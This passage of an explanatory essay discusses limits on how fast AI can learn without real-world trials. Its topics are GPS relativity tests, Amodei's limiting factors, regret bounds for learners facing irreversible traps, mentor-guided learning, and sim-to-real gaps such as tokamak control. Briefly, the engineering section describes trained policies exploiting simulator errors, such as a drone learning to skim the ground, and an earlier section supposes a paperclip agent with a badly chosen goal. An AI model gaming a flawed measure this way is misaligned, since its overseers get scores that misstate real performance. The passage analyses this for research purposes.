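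Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Software engineers release programs that don't quite work and fix them as complaints come in, because each attempt costs little. A failed probe is a disaster, so its designers work much harder to get it right beforehand. They also fit it with general-purpose instruments controlled from Earth, so they can run new experiments without another launch. The comparison shows that people need fewer trials when trials are expensive enough, but not that thought replaces trials altogether, since engineers test a probe's parts on the ground for years and the physics of spaceflight is unusually well understood.

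They give GPS as an example of skipping the test. They write that its satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not, so that the system would work either way. According to Kaiser's reconstruction, the real arrangement was a switch for the correction. Einstein's theory predicts that a clock in a GPS orbit should run fast, because weaker gravity speeds it up by more than its motion slows it down. The difference is 445 parts in a trillion, or about 38 millionths of a second a day. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so a system that ignored the effect would soon be useless.

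Some engineers doubted that the effect was real. They launched the first GPS satellite in June 1977 with the correction switched off, watched its clock for about 200 days, and found that it ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion. They then turned the correction on by command, and the satellite's clock ran at the same rate as those on the ground. If the theory had been wrong, a second command would have turned the correction off again.

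The engineers therefore still ran a trial, but designed it so that either result would be harmless. They could do this because they had to cover only two possibilities, which differed by one number that they could change by radio. Designing a drug that is safe under ten theories of how it acts in the liver is much harder. Such a drug may not exist, and if it does, finding it is most of the work.

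Having the right theory of relativity did not prevent mistakes in applying it to GPS. Some contractors counted the same relativistic effect twice. A group of outside physicists warned that the satellites' rotation around the Earth would put their clocks out by nine millionths of a second, 3,000 times the permitted error. Two expert panels spent about two years establishing that the design already dealt with this. In 1985 a physicist posted replacement chips to colleagues because a bug in their ground receivers had disabled the relativistic correction. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a trial tests the whole device, including the parts nobody thought to check.

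### The teenage driver

The AI Futures Project makes a simpler argument against the speed limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but many teenagers learn to drive within months, and some learn after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Any limit on how fast something can learn to drive must therefore be very loose. The group attributes the difference to data efficiency, its term for sample efficiency, and treats it as a variable to estimate in a forecast. It adds that data efficiency varies between people by orders of magnitude.

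As with forecasting, the group sees no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level. Evolution shaped people for life on the African savannah, not for learning as much as possible from each example of a modern task. The most skilled person in a city of a million is usually better than the most skilled person in a village of 100. The group compares treating the best performance so far as the limit to watching the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

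The teenager has a head start, however. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, so 20 hours of driving practice make up about one part in 4,500 of the experience that the new driver uses. During the rest, the teenager learned to judge distances, recognise a child who might run into the road and guess what other people will do. A self-driving company that compares its test miles with those 20 hours leaves out nearly all of that experience.

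Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the teenager's brain, through trials in which most failures were fatal, but it must have supplied mainly a good way of learning rather than a store of knowledge. The human genome has three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to describe the brain's wiring in detail. Engineers might therefore find a good way of learning without repeating evolution. They have not yet found one that learns as much as a child from as little experience, and, as Reed pointed out, they would need varied real problems to test candidates on.

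Every child has to spend those 16 years separately, but a company can train a general system once and copy it into every car. Most of the teenager's preparation was cheap and safe, since it consisted of looking around and moving about at low speed. So the comparison supports the claim that a learner with enough other experience needs few dangerous trials to learn to drive. It does not show how much of that experience an AI can get from video, text and simulators.

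A second difficulty with the comparison is that a new AI must show the public it is safe, however quickly it learns. A driving examiner can license a teenager after watching for less than an hour because we know from a century of experience roughly how people who pass the test go on to drive. A new AI has no such record. Suppose a company wants to show, from driving alone, that its cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. If the cars cause deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 3/*r*. American roads see about one death for every 80 million miles, so the company needs some 240 million miles without a death. An AI that learns more efficiently needs just as many. The company can shorten the wait by counting minor crashes, which are more common, or by persuading regulators to trust a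 simulator.

The AI Futures Project expects data efficiency to help with social knowledge too. Writing in 2025, when ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day, the group asked how efficient an AI would have to be to extract something useful from them. The AI could probably learn a lot about what people want and believe. But people who discuss taxes with a chatbot all live under existing tax rules. To find out what an untried rule would do, the AI would have to infer it from similar cases, or a government would have to try it.

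### Where more intelligence stops helping

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and Yudkowsky and Soares's. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world within days and the idea that it would achieve little because data and institutions would hold it back.

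Borrowing from economics, Amodei suggests asking how much a task would gain from extra intelligence, and what would limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five such limiting factors. The last column below sorts them into speed limits and ceilings, terms he does not use.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Speed limit or ceiling? |
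|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and many experiments must follow one another | Speed limit |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their theories | Speed limit, unless nobody can ever collect the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Ceiling |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Speed limit, or a ceiling where society forbids the trial |
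| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Ceiling |

Particle physicists have many theories that fit the existing data about equally well, so by Bayes' rule those data do little to favor one over another. Amodei doubts that the physicists would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. On a panel that Physics World reported, a speaker named Cranmer said that particle physics already has theories that predict some quantities to several decimal places, so AI could not easily invent a replacement from scratch. Cranmer suggested working on the flow of the atmosphere instead. David Silver, on the same panel, agreed that reinforcement learning isn't always the right tool.

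Chaos sets a firmer limit. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting each other, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A measurement a million times more precise adds 20 days. Better reasoning and faster computers are subject to the same limit.

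Most of the other limits weaken with time. Amodei expects a shortage of data and experiments to limit AI at first, and then expects AI to find ways around it, for example by developing cell cultures to study questions that now require live animals. He thinks a small number of new tools and techniques, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often develop these tools, which suggests to him that finding them takes skill more than luck.

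His best example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it is based on, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. CRISPR is better evidence than relativity that rereading old data can lead to discoveries, because it comes from a field where experiments are slow and messy. But biologists spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out how the bacterial system works, and without those results even a brilliant reader would have had little evidence to work from.

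Amodei concludes that some experiments have to happen "a certain 'irreducible' number of times" to reveal what nobody can deduce. He thinks that *k* in the formula for *T* is small but not zero, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a good reasoner can often bring it close to zero. Amodei also thinks that many discoveries don't depend on each other, so many AI biologists could pursue them in parallel. So he expects decades of biological progress within several years, but doubts that it could all happen in one. He applies the same reasoning to AI itself, which has to wait for the world to respond when it learns from it, whether during a conversation or in training. He expects AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than many people imagine, because shortages of other things will matter more as intelligence grows.

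### Why Silver and Sutton want contact with the world

Silver and Sutton are more doubtful than Yudkowsky and Soares about what an AI could achieve by thinking alone. They argue that an AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things, one trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton say that an AI without contact with the world would become an echo chamber for what people already believe.

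Einstein went beyond Newton's theory of gravity mostly by thinking, so general relativity looks like an exception to Silver and Sutton's account, but he could do this partly because other people had already measured Mercury's orbit and the speed of light. Quantum mechanics fits their account better. Physicists arrived at it because older theories kept giving wrong answers about light and atoms, and it is so strange that hardly anyone would have proposed it without those failures.

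The proposed agent would still do much of its learning in simulation. It would build a world model, a simulator learned from its own experience, and use it to choose actions. A health assistant, for instance, might predict how a user's sleep and heart rate would respond if it recommended a local gym or a podcast. It would pick the better option, see what happened and correct the model. One real trial can therefore improve thousands of simulated ones. But the model is least reliable for actions the agent has never tried, and those are also the actions that lead to most new discoveries.

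Silver and Sutton expect such agents to run their own experiments and to produce new materials and drugs at an unprecedented pace. They also concede that physical experience takes time. Even a drug designed by an AI needs real-world trials, which nobody can complete overnight, and they say this may be "a natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. They count this as a safety benefit of their approach. Both predictions can be true, because research can become much faster and still have to wait for its slowest experiments.

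Slow trials would probably limit AI research less than drug research. Testing a new training method takes computer time, and researchers can often try it on a small model within days. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up its own development inside AI companies for roughly this reason. If that happened, an AI could become far better at designing drugs while clinical trials took as long as ever.

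Silver and Sutton see another safety benefit in learning from experience. People can often correct an agent's badly chosen goal by trial and error as they see what the agent does. In their example, signs of human concern lead to a change in a paperclip-making agent's goal before it uses up the Earth's resources. This depends on people noticing the mistake while they can still reverse it.

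## What learning theory proves about mistakes that cannot be undone

Silver and Sutton hope that people will correct an agent's badly chosen goal, but that hope holds only while the damage can be undone. Learning theorists have studied what happens when it cannot. Their main result is a limit on how well any learner can do, however fast or clever it is.

Theorists usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions and, for every state and action, a reward and a set of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that the reward and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. A water pump, for example, might be working, worn or broken, and each day its operator can run it or service it. Running a worn pump might earn a reward of 1, for a full day's water, with a one-in-ten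 chance that the pump breaks overnight. An operator who knew all these numbers could calculate the best policy, but a learner has to discover them by acting.

The price of discovery is regret, the total reward a learner loses, compared with a reference policy, while it learns. If the reference policy would expect to collect *R*\*(*T*) over *T* steps and the learner expects to collect *R*(*T*) from the same starting point, then

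Regret(*T*) = *R*\*(*T*) − *R*(*T*)

The reference is usually the best possible policy. It can also be a mentor, a more experienced agent (usually a person) whom the learner can ask what to do.

Suppose a learner's regret after *T* steps is 3√*T*. The learner loses 300 points in its first 10,000 steps, or 0.03 a step, and 3,000 points in its first million, or 0.003 a step. Its average performance approaches the reference, and theorists call such regret sublinear. If regret is instead *T*/2, the learner still loses half a point a step after a billion steps. When regret grows in proportion to *T*, the learner's average performance therefore stays below the reference by a fixed amount.

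### Two doors

A learner faces two doors it cannot tell apart. One leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, the other to a place that gives 0 forever, and neither place has an exit. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Whatever its strategy, the learner goes through the left door with some probability *p*. If Heaven is on the left, its expected regret over *T* steps is (1 − *p*)*T*. If Heaven is on the right, its expected regret is *pT*. These add up to *T*, so at least one of them is *T*/2 or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly *T*/2, which is the lowest worst-case regret any strategy can achieve. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the learner has no evidence about which door leads to Heaven and can only get it by going through one, which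 it can't undo.

Suppose a third door leads to a room that pays 0.5 a step and that the learner can leave at any time. A learner that stays there forever has a regret of *T*/2 in either world. The safe room therefore doesn't lower the worst-case expected regret, though it replaces an all-or-nothing gamble with a guaranteed half of the maximum reward. Waiting in the room before gambling doesn't help either, because nothing the learner sees there gives it information about the other doors.

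A learner that never takes the risk can get a reward of at most 0.5, though 1 is possible. If the safe room gave a reward of 0.9, the limit would be 0.9. In general, a cautious learner can do no better than the best option it can confirm is safe.

A learner that must stay safe can still improve well beyond where it began. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) presents an algorithm that alternates between computing the largest region in which it can be sure of staying safe and improving its model of the environment, which may reveal that the safe region is larger than it seemed. The region keeps growing until no safe action can teach the learner anything that would extend it, and anything better outside the region remains out of reach. In tests on classic control tasks, the algorithm quickly came close to this limit without breaking a safety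 constraint.

### What a question or a good guess is worth

Suppose the learner can ask one question of a mentor who knows which door leads to Heaven. If asking uses up a step, the learner's regret is 1, however large *T* is.

A good guess helps almost as much. If the learner has read about similar doors and is right 99% of the time about which one leads to Heaven, its expected regret falls from *T*/2 to *T*/100, which is 50 times smaller but still grows in proportion to *T*. Of 100 such learners, about 99 lose nothing and one loses everything. The better reasoning that Yudkowsky and Soares describe can turn a 50% guess into a 99% one without any trial, unless past observations would be exactly the same in both worlds.

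Whether the learner should act on a 99% guess depends on how bad the trap is. If Hell gives a reward of 0, going through the door yields 0.99 a step on average and staying in the safe room yields 0.5, so a learner that maximizes average reward should go through the door. But if Hell gives a reward of −*L* a step, going through the door yields 0.99 − 0.01*L* on average, which is less than 0.5 once *L* exceeds 49. The learner should then stay in the room, even though this limits it to 0.5 a step.

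The risk grows when the choice is repeated. A learner that faces a new pair of doors every week and chooses correctly 99% of the time has only about a 50% chance of having avoided Hell after 69 weeks. A 1% error rate that would be excellent in a game is disastrous here because a single error loses all later reward.

### Why most guarantees assume a way back

Learning theory contains many proofs that a program will learn to perform almost perfectly, and nearly all of them assume there are no traps, meaning mistakes the program cannot undo. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives such a proof for an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm works out which environments are consistent with its data so far, picks the most rewarding one, and acts as if it were there, an approach known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimistic guess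 is wrong, the learner soon finds out from the data, returns, and tries something else.

How quickly it can return is therefore part of the guarantee. Jaksch and colleagues define the diameter, *D*, of an environment by taking every pair of states, finding the average number of steps needed to get from one to the other by the quickest route, and keeping the largest of these numbers. If a broken pump takes 30 days on average to replace, and each step is a day, the diameter is at least 30. For an environment with *S* states and *A* actions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

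Regret(*T*) ≤ 34 · *D* · *S* · √(*A* · *T* · log(*T*/δ))

They also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(*D* · *S* · *A* · *T*) in some environment of this size.

Both bounds grow more slowly than *T*, so as long as the diameter *D* is finite, the learner's average performance approaches the best possible. A larger diameter only delays this. If replacing the pump took 300 days instead of 30, and this was what set the diameter, the learner would need about a hundred times as many steps for the upper bound to guarantee the same average loss. Under the lower bound, the number of steps would grow by a factor of ten.

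If nobody can replace the pump, there is no route from "broken" to "working", so the diameter is infinite and the guarantee is empty. An infinite diameter doesn't by itself prove that learning fails, because an irreversible change for the better, such as removing a kidney that a patient is better off without, also makes the diameter infinite. The proof that failure is sometimes unavoidable comes from the Heaven or Hell problem. Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound.

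Other guarantees avoid the problem by assuming a reset after every trial, as in chess. A third group allows traps but measures success against the best policy from the learner's current state, regardless of how it got there. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" then counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from inside. They consider this unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

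Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, writes that algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This is acceptable in a simulator, but Kosoy gives spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as examples where it is not, if the simulator leaves out some of the physical world's complications.

### An agent that has to try everything

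*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one natural definition of learning everything worth knowing, no explorer can do so and survive, however careful it is.

Asymptotic optimality is easier to satisfy than sublinear regret because it does not penalise an agent for having fallen into a trap. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually matches what the best policy could get from the agent's current position. The weak version requires this only on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent can meet the strong version under ordinary ways of discounting the future. Later agents meet it by exploring at random moments.

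The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost perfect rewards forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent that can no longer destroy itself is incapacitated in the same way that an autopilot with no means of crashing the plane is no longer flying it.

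The proof concerns an agent that must be optimal in every possible world. Suppose the agent has jumped off a ledge five times, been hurt each time, and decided never to jump again. Some computable world matches everything it has seen, but in that world a sixth jump brings perfect rewards forever. If the agent never jumps again, it will not be optimal in that world, so it has to jump a sixth time, and for the same reason a seventh. It must try every available action infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

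One objection is that no sensible agent would try to be optimal in every possible world, and Cohen and colleagues largely agree. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. They also give an example of an agent that stops exploring for good reasons. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent values a reward at each step at 90% of the same reward one step earlier.

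Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102 in 103. Another attempt would then have a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent should take its 0.5 and stop trying the action, even though it will then never find out if the action starts giving a reward later.

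A sensible agent can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion, but only by giving up the guarantee that it will eventually find the best policy. Its learning is limited because it reasonably judges the remaining possibilities too unlikely to be worth trying. An agent with better judgment would abandon fewer good options, though it could not be certain of abandoning none.

### Learning from a mentor

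Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and its probability of deferring falls to zero over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the agents that try everything.

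However, their guarantee still measures performance from wherever the agent is. Kosoy and Plaut et al. prove stronger guarantees, in which regret includes the full loss from a trap. A learner that enters Hell while the reference policy enters Heaven therefore has a regret of nearly *T*.

Plaut and colleagues' learner starts with no knowledge of the environment and never sees a reward. On each step it can ask the mentor, who shows it what to do. It decides when to ask by relying on an assumption called local generalisation, under which an action the mentor chose in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. If the mentor would leave a 3 mm spot on an X-ray alone, then leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone is probably safe too, provided the two images are otherwise alike. The learner picks a possible action and looks for a similar earlier state in which the mentor chose the same one. It takes the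 action if it finds such a state and asks the mentor if it doesn't.

Asking for help and assuming local generalisation are both necessary in general. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proved that unless the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Without local generalisation, even a mentor whose choices are easy to learn is not enough to avoid catastrophe.

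Kosoy's learner knows more at the start, because it has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the mentor would never take that action in that situation. If one does, the learner lets the mentor decide. This works because the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe.

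| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| What the mentor must do | Choose consistently, following a rule simple enough to learn | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action |
| What the learner needs | A way to measure how similar two states are | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one |
| Possible states | Infinitely many | Finitely many |
| Reference for regret | The mentor | The best possible policy |
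| Requests for help | A shrinking share of all steps | A shrinking share of all steps |

The biggest difference is the benchmark each learner is measured against. Plaut and colleagues' learner gets all its information from the mentor's choices, so it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, even if the mentor is mediocre. Kosoy's learner can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor takes the best action, worth 1, a tenth of the time and otherwise takes a safe one worth 0.5. The mentor averages 0.55 a step, but the learner's average approaches 1, because it learns from the mentor which actions are safe and uses its own observations to find the best one.

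Kosoy's theorem still requires that the mentor sometimes take the best action, so it does not cover a treatment that no doctor would ever prescribe. The requirement applies to each action separately, so the best sequence of actions can be one the mentor has never carried out. For example, a chess novice who moves at random will occasionally play the best move in any position, even if the novice never plays a whole perfect game.

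### How fast the guarantees fade

Plaut and colleagues' regret bound grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of measurements needed to describe a state. They first bound the total irreversible damage the learner does, and this bound shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). A single mistake can reduce the reward at every later step, so the lost reward may be up to about *T* times as large as the damage, and multiplying by *T* gives the exponent in the regret bound.

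Since the exponent is below 1 for every *n*, the learner always catches up with the mentor eventually. The table shows how long this takes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Measurements per state (*n*) | Exponent | Average loss per step after a million steps | Steps until average loss is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
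| 10 | 0.955 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

10²² is far more than AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess, and a medical record with only ten measurements would be very short. The number of questions to the mentor has the same exponent. These numbers are so large because a learner that must have seen something similar before acting needs examples from across the space of possible states. If it needs one example every tenth of the way along each scale, it needs 10 examples for one measurement, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. Theorists call this the curse of dimensionality.

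According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which every mistake is recoverable. So with a mentor and a good measure of similarity, irreversible mistakes apparently need not make learning much slower than it would be without them.

The figures are also upper bounds, and real learners may do much better. Plaut and colleagues expect the rate to improve considerably if the learner starts with a set of past records, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. A patient's hundred measurements may also vary together, so that a few numbers capture most of the differences that matter.

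Kosoy's bound has no such exponent, but it weakens as the number of hypotheses, *N*, grows. If the learner plans about *H* steps ahead, its regret grows as *H* to the power 3/4 and its requests for help as *H* to the power 1/4. For *H* of 100 million, that is a loss of 1% and about 100 requests, ignoring constants, which matter. The bound also grows roughly as *N* to the power 1.5, so ten times as many hypotheses require a horizon about a million times as long for the same guarantee. A learner that seriously considers a thousand theories of how a drug works would need an impractically long horizon before the theorem guaranteed anything.

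### Less help, or none

Two more recent papers relax these conditions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the finite list of states and allows almost any environment that a computer could simulate. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers give it a prior under which a reward as low as −*L* is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has strong evidence that familiar behaviour won't lead to −*L*, but no such evidence about new behaviour. Suppose *L* is 10, the agent currently earns 0.8, and a new scheme might earn 1. A 2% chance that the scheme earns −10 instead is enough to make the agent keep to its familiar behaviour.

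The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. It also hands over at random, with a probability of about 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million, so that it keeps learning from mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it matches or outdoes its best mentor on all but roughly *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps, which is about 10,000 steps in a million. They also prove that, if an event is simple enough for a short program to recognise, the agent's own reward-seeking never causes it before a mentor has. The second theorem matters because the first measures performance from the agent's current position, so an agent that was already trapped would still satisfy it.

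The agent is an idealisation that no computer can run exactly, and the explicit bound is loose. With one mentor, *L* = 10 and a prior probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰ for the true environment, the bound gives no guarantee for the first 60 trillion steps. The more interesting result is that the agent's reluctance keeps it away from new kinds of success as well as new kinds of trouble, unless a mentor goes first.

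Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner with no mentor. It receives a series of cases and can act or abstain in each. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Acting gives at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The learner knows that acting is worthwhile in the most familiar case, and that similar cases have similar results.

Some caution is provably necessary. If cases are spread out widely enough, a learner that always acts on the first case, as standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret from that one decision. But caution provably isn't always enough. If every case is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and the learner may as well abstain forever, which limits its reward to 0.

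In between, careful learning works. The learner acts only on cases close enough to the familiar one that the worst possible result is bearable. For example, if moving one unit away from a known case can change the reward by at most 0.1, then a trial two units away from a case with a reward of 0.5 has a reward of at least 0.3. The learner also stops acting on any type of case that has clearly turned out badly. It avoids the ceiling because it can learn from mild failures, which the Heaven or Hell problem doesn't allow because it has no intermediate steps.

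Liaw and Plaut prove sublinear regret for any fixed mix of cases. For the cases near enough to try, the exponent is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of measurements. This is 0.75 for two measurements and 0.92 for ten, so the curse of dimensionality remains. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that their model contains no permanent traps. In it, any single loss, however large, becomes negligible if the learner continues for long enough, which isn't true of a fatal crash.

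### Whose trap it is

The proofs show that no learner, however intelligent, can guarantee the best outcome when the decisive action is irreversible and the learner has neither experience that helps predict the result nor anyone to ask. Whether real problems meet these conditions is an empirical question that depends partly on how many copies of a problem there are.

Suppose the learner faces 1,000 identical pairs of doors, each with its own separate traveller. It can send one traveller through the left door, see what happens, and direct the other 999 correctly, even if the first is trapped in Hell. Its expected regret is *T*/2 out of a possible 1,000*T*, or 0.05%. Many medical and engineering failures are like this. When a drug kills one patient, for example, researchers learn something that may save others. In such fields, irreversibility alone does not limit what AI can learn, though a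 ban on the first attempt still could.

The theorem applies fully to things that exist in only one copy, such as a planet's climate or a country's constitution. But even then, people usually have some evidence about which of the two worlds they are in, because they have seen other countries and earlier climates and can often make changes gradually.

Learning theory doesn't establish how well a learner can recognise an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs a perfect measure of similarity, and they describe detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem. A program may fail to detect that an X-ray from a new type of scanner is unlike anything it has learned from. It will then act when it should have asked for help, and the proof will no longer apply. How often this happens has to be measured separately for each system and each field.

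## Engineering: when a simulator can stand in for the real machine

When mistakes in the real world would do too much damage, an AI can often make them in a simulator first. A simulated drone that hits a wall wastes only a moment of computing time, and the program restarts the flight at once. Engineering is an obvious use for simulators because physicists worked out the laws that govern motors, magnets and airflow long ago. But a simulator of a physical machine is always somewhat wrong, unlike AlphaZero's simulator of chess, which follows the rules of the game exactly. Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the real machine.

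### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulator's next state matches the real machine's 99% of the time, whatever state the machine is in and whatever the learner does. The learner can earn up to 1 point a step, and it values each step's reward at 99% of the same reward one step earlier, so its discount factor, γ, is 0.99. The highest discounted total it can earn is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points.

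Now run one policy both in the simulator and on the real machine, from the same starting state. The chance that the two runs still agree is 99% after one step and 37% after 100. While they agree, they earn the same rewards. In the worst case, the simulated run goes on earning 1 point a step after they part, and the real run earns nothing more. If ε is the simulator's error rate per step, the two totals can then differ by as much as

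1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 − 50.25, or about half the maximum. So a simulator that is right 99% of the time at each step can predict 100 points for a policy that earns about 50 in reality. Theorists call this result the simulation lemma. The table gives the largest possible difference as a share of the maximum reward, for learners that look different distances ahead.

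| Steps the learner looks ahead, 1/(1 − γ) | 1% error per step | 0.1% error | 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A learner that plans ten times further ahead needs a simulator ten times as accurate to keep the same guarantee. Choosing a policy can also double the loss, because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. At 1% error and 100 steps, the doubled loss could reach almost all of the 100 points, which makes the guarantee worthless.

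Real machines usually do much better than this bound, because the lemma assumes that a machine never recovers from an error. A drone that drifts five centimetres off course can detect the drift and steer back. The lemma also treats every mismatch as total, although a simulated drone one millimetre away from the real one is nearly as useful as a perfect copy. The bound matters most for long tasks in which the learner gets little feedback.

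### How a policy exploits a simulator's mistakes

Training magnifies the effect of a simulator's errors because it tends to select policies whose simulated scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 policies would each earn 50 points on the real machine, and the simulator's estimate for each is typically 5 points too high or too low. The highest score in the simulator will be about 66, and the extra 16 points are all error. With a million policies, the highest score will be about 74.

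A search-based learner makes this kind of selection throughout its training. If a simulator leaves out the rough air close to the ground, a racing drone may learn to skim the ground because that is the fastest route in the simulator. More practice in the same simulator makes the drone better at skimming. This is the Goodhart's law problem that Reed described, with the simulated score as the measure.

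One defence is to randomise the simulator by changing the drone's weight, drag and motor strength for each simulated flight, so a trick that depends on one exact value fails on the next flight. The policy has to work across the whole range of values, which tends to make it cautious. For it to work on the real drone, the drone's true values have to lie within or near that range.

A second defence is to correct the simulator with a little real data. The engineer runs the policy on the real machine, measures the difference between the simulator's predictions and what happened, adds that difference to the simulator and trains again. The engineer can also end a simulated run with a penalty whenever the policy enters a region where the simulator is known to be inaccurate.

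### Plasma in a Swiss tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms. To keep the plasma from touching the walls, a control system has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. Engineers normally build this system from many separate controllers and have to redo much of the work for each new plasma shape.

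Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced most of that system with one neural network. They worked on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. The network read about 90 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second. It learned entirely in a simulator, with 5,000 copies running in parallel, usually for one to three days.

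The simulator left out how heat moves through the plasma and used two adjustable numbers to describe how pressure and current vary inside it. Degrave and colleagues varied these numbers and the plasma's electrical resistance from run to run, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They did not give the network the values, so it had to learn to work with all of them. They also simulated the delays and noise of the real sensors and power supplies.

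Degrave and colleagues used penalties to keep the policy away from known problems. For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when the current in a coil changes direction. They penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to raise the voltage so that the current crossed zero quickly.

On the real machine, a conventional controller started each plasma and then handed control to the network, which nobody adjusted further. In the first full test, the plasma's edge was typically 0.75 centimetres from its target, and the goal was to stay within 2 centimetres. The network later produced several difficult shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, which it held for the planned fifth of a second.

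The simulation lemma would have given little reassurance here. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so at 10,000 steps a second the learner looked ahead about a hundredth of a second. In the tallest plasma they tried, a small uncorrected vertical drift would have grown more than a millionfold in that time. The controller succeeded because it measured and corrected the drift about seven times in the time the drift would have taken to almost triple.

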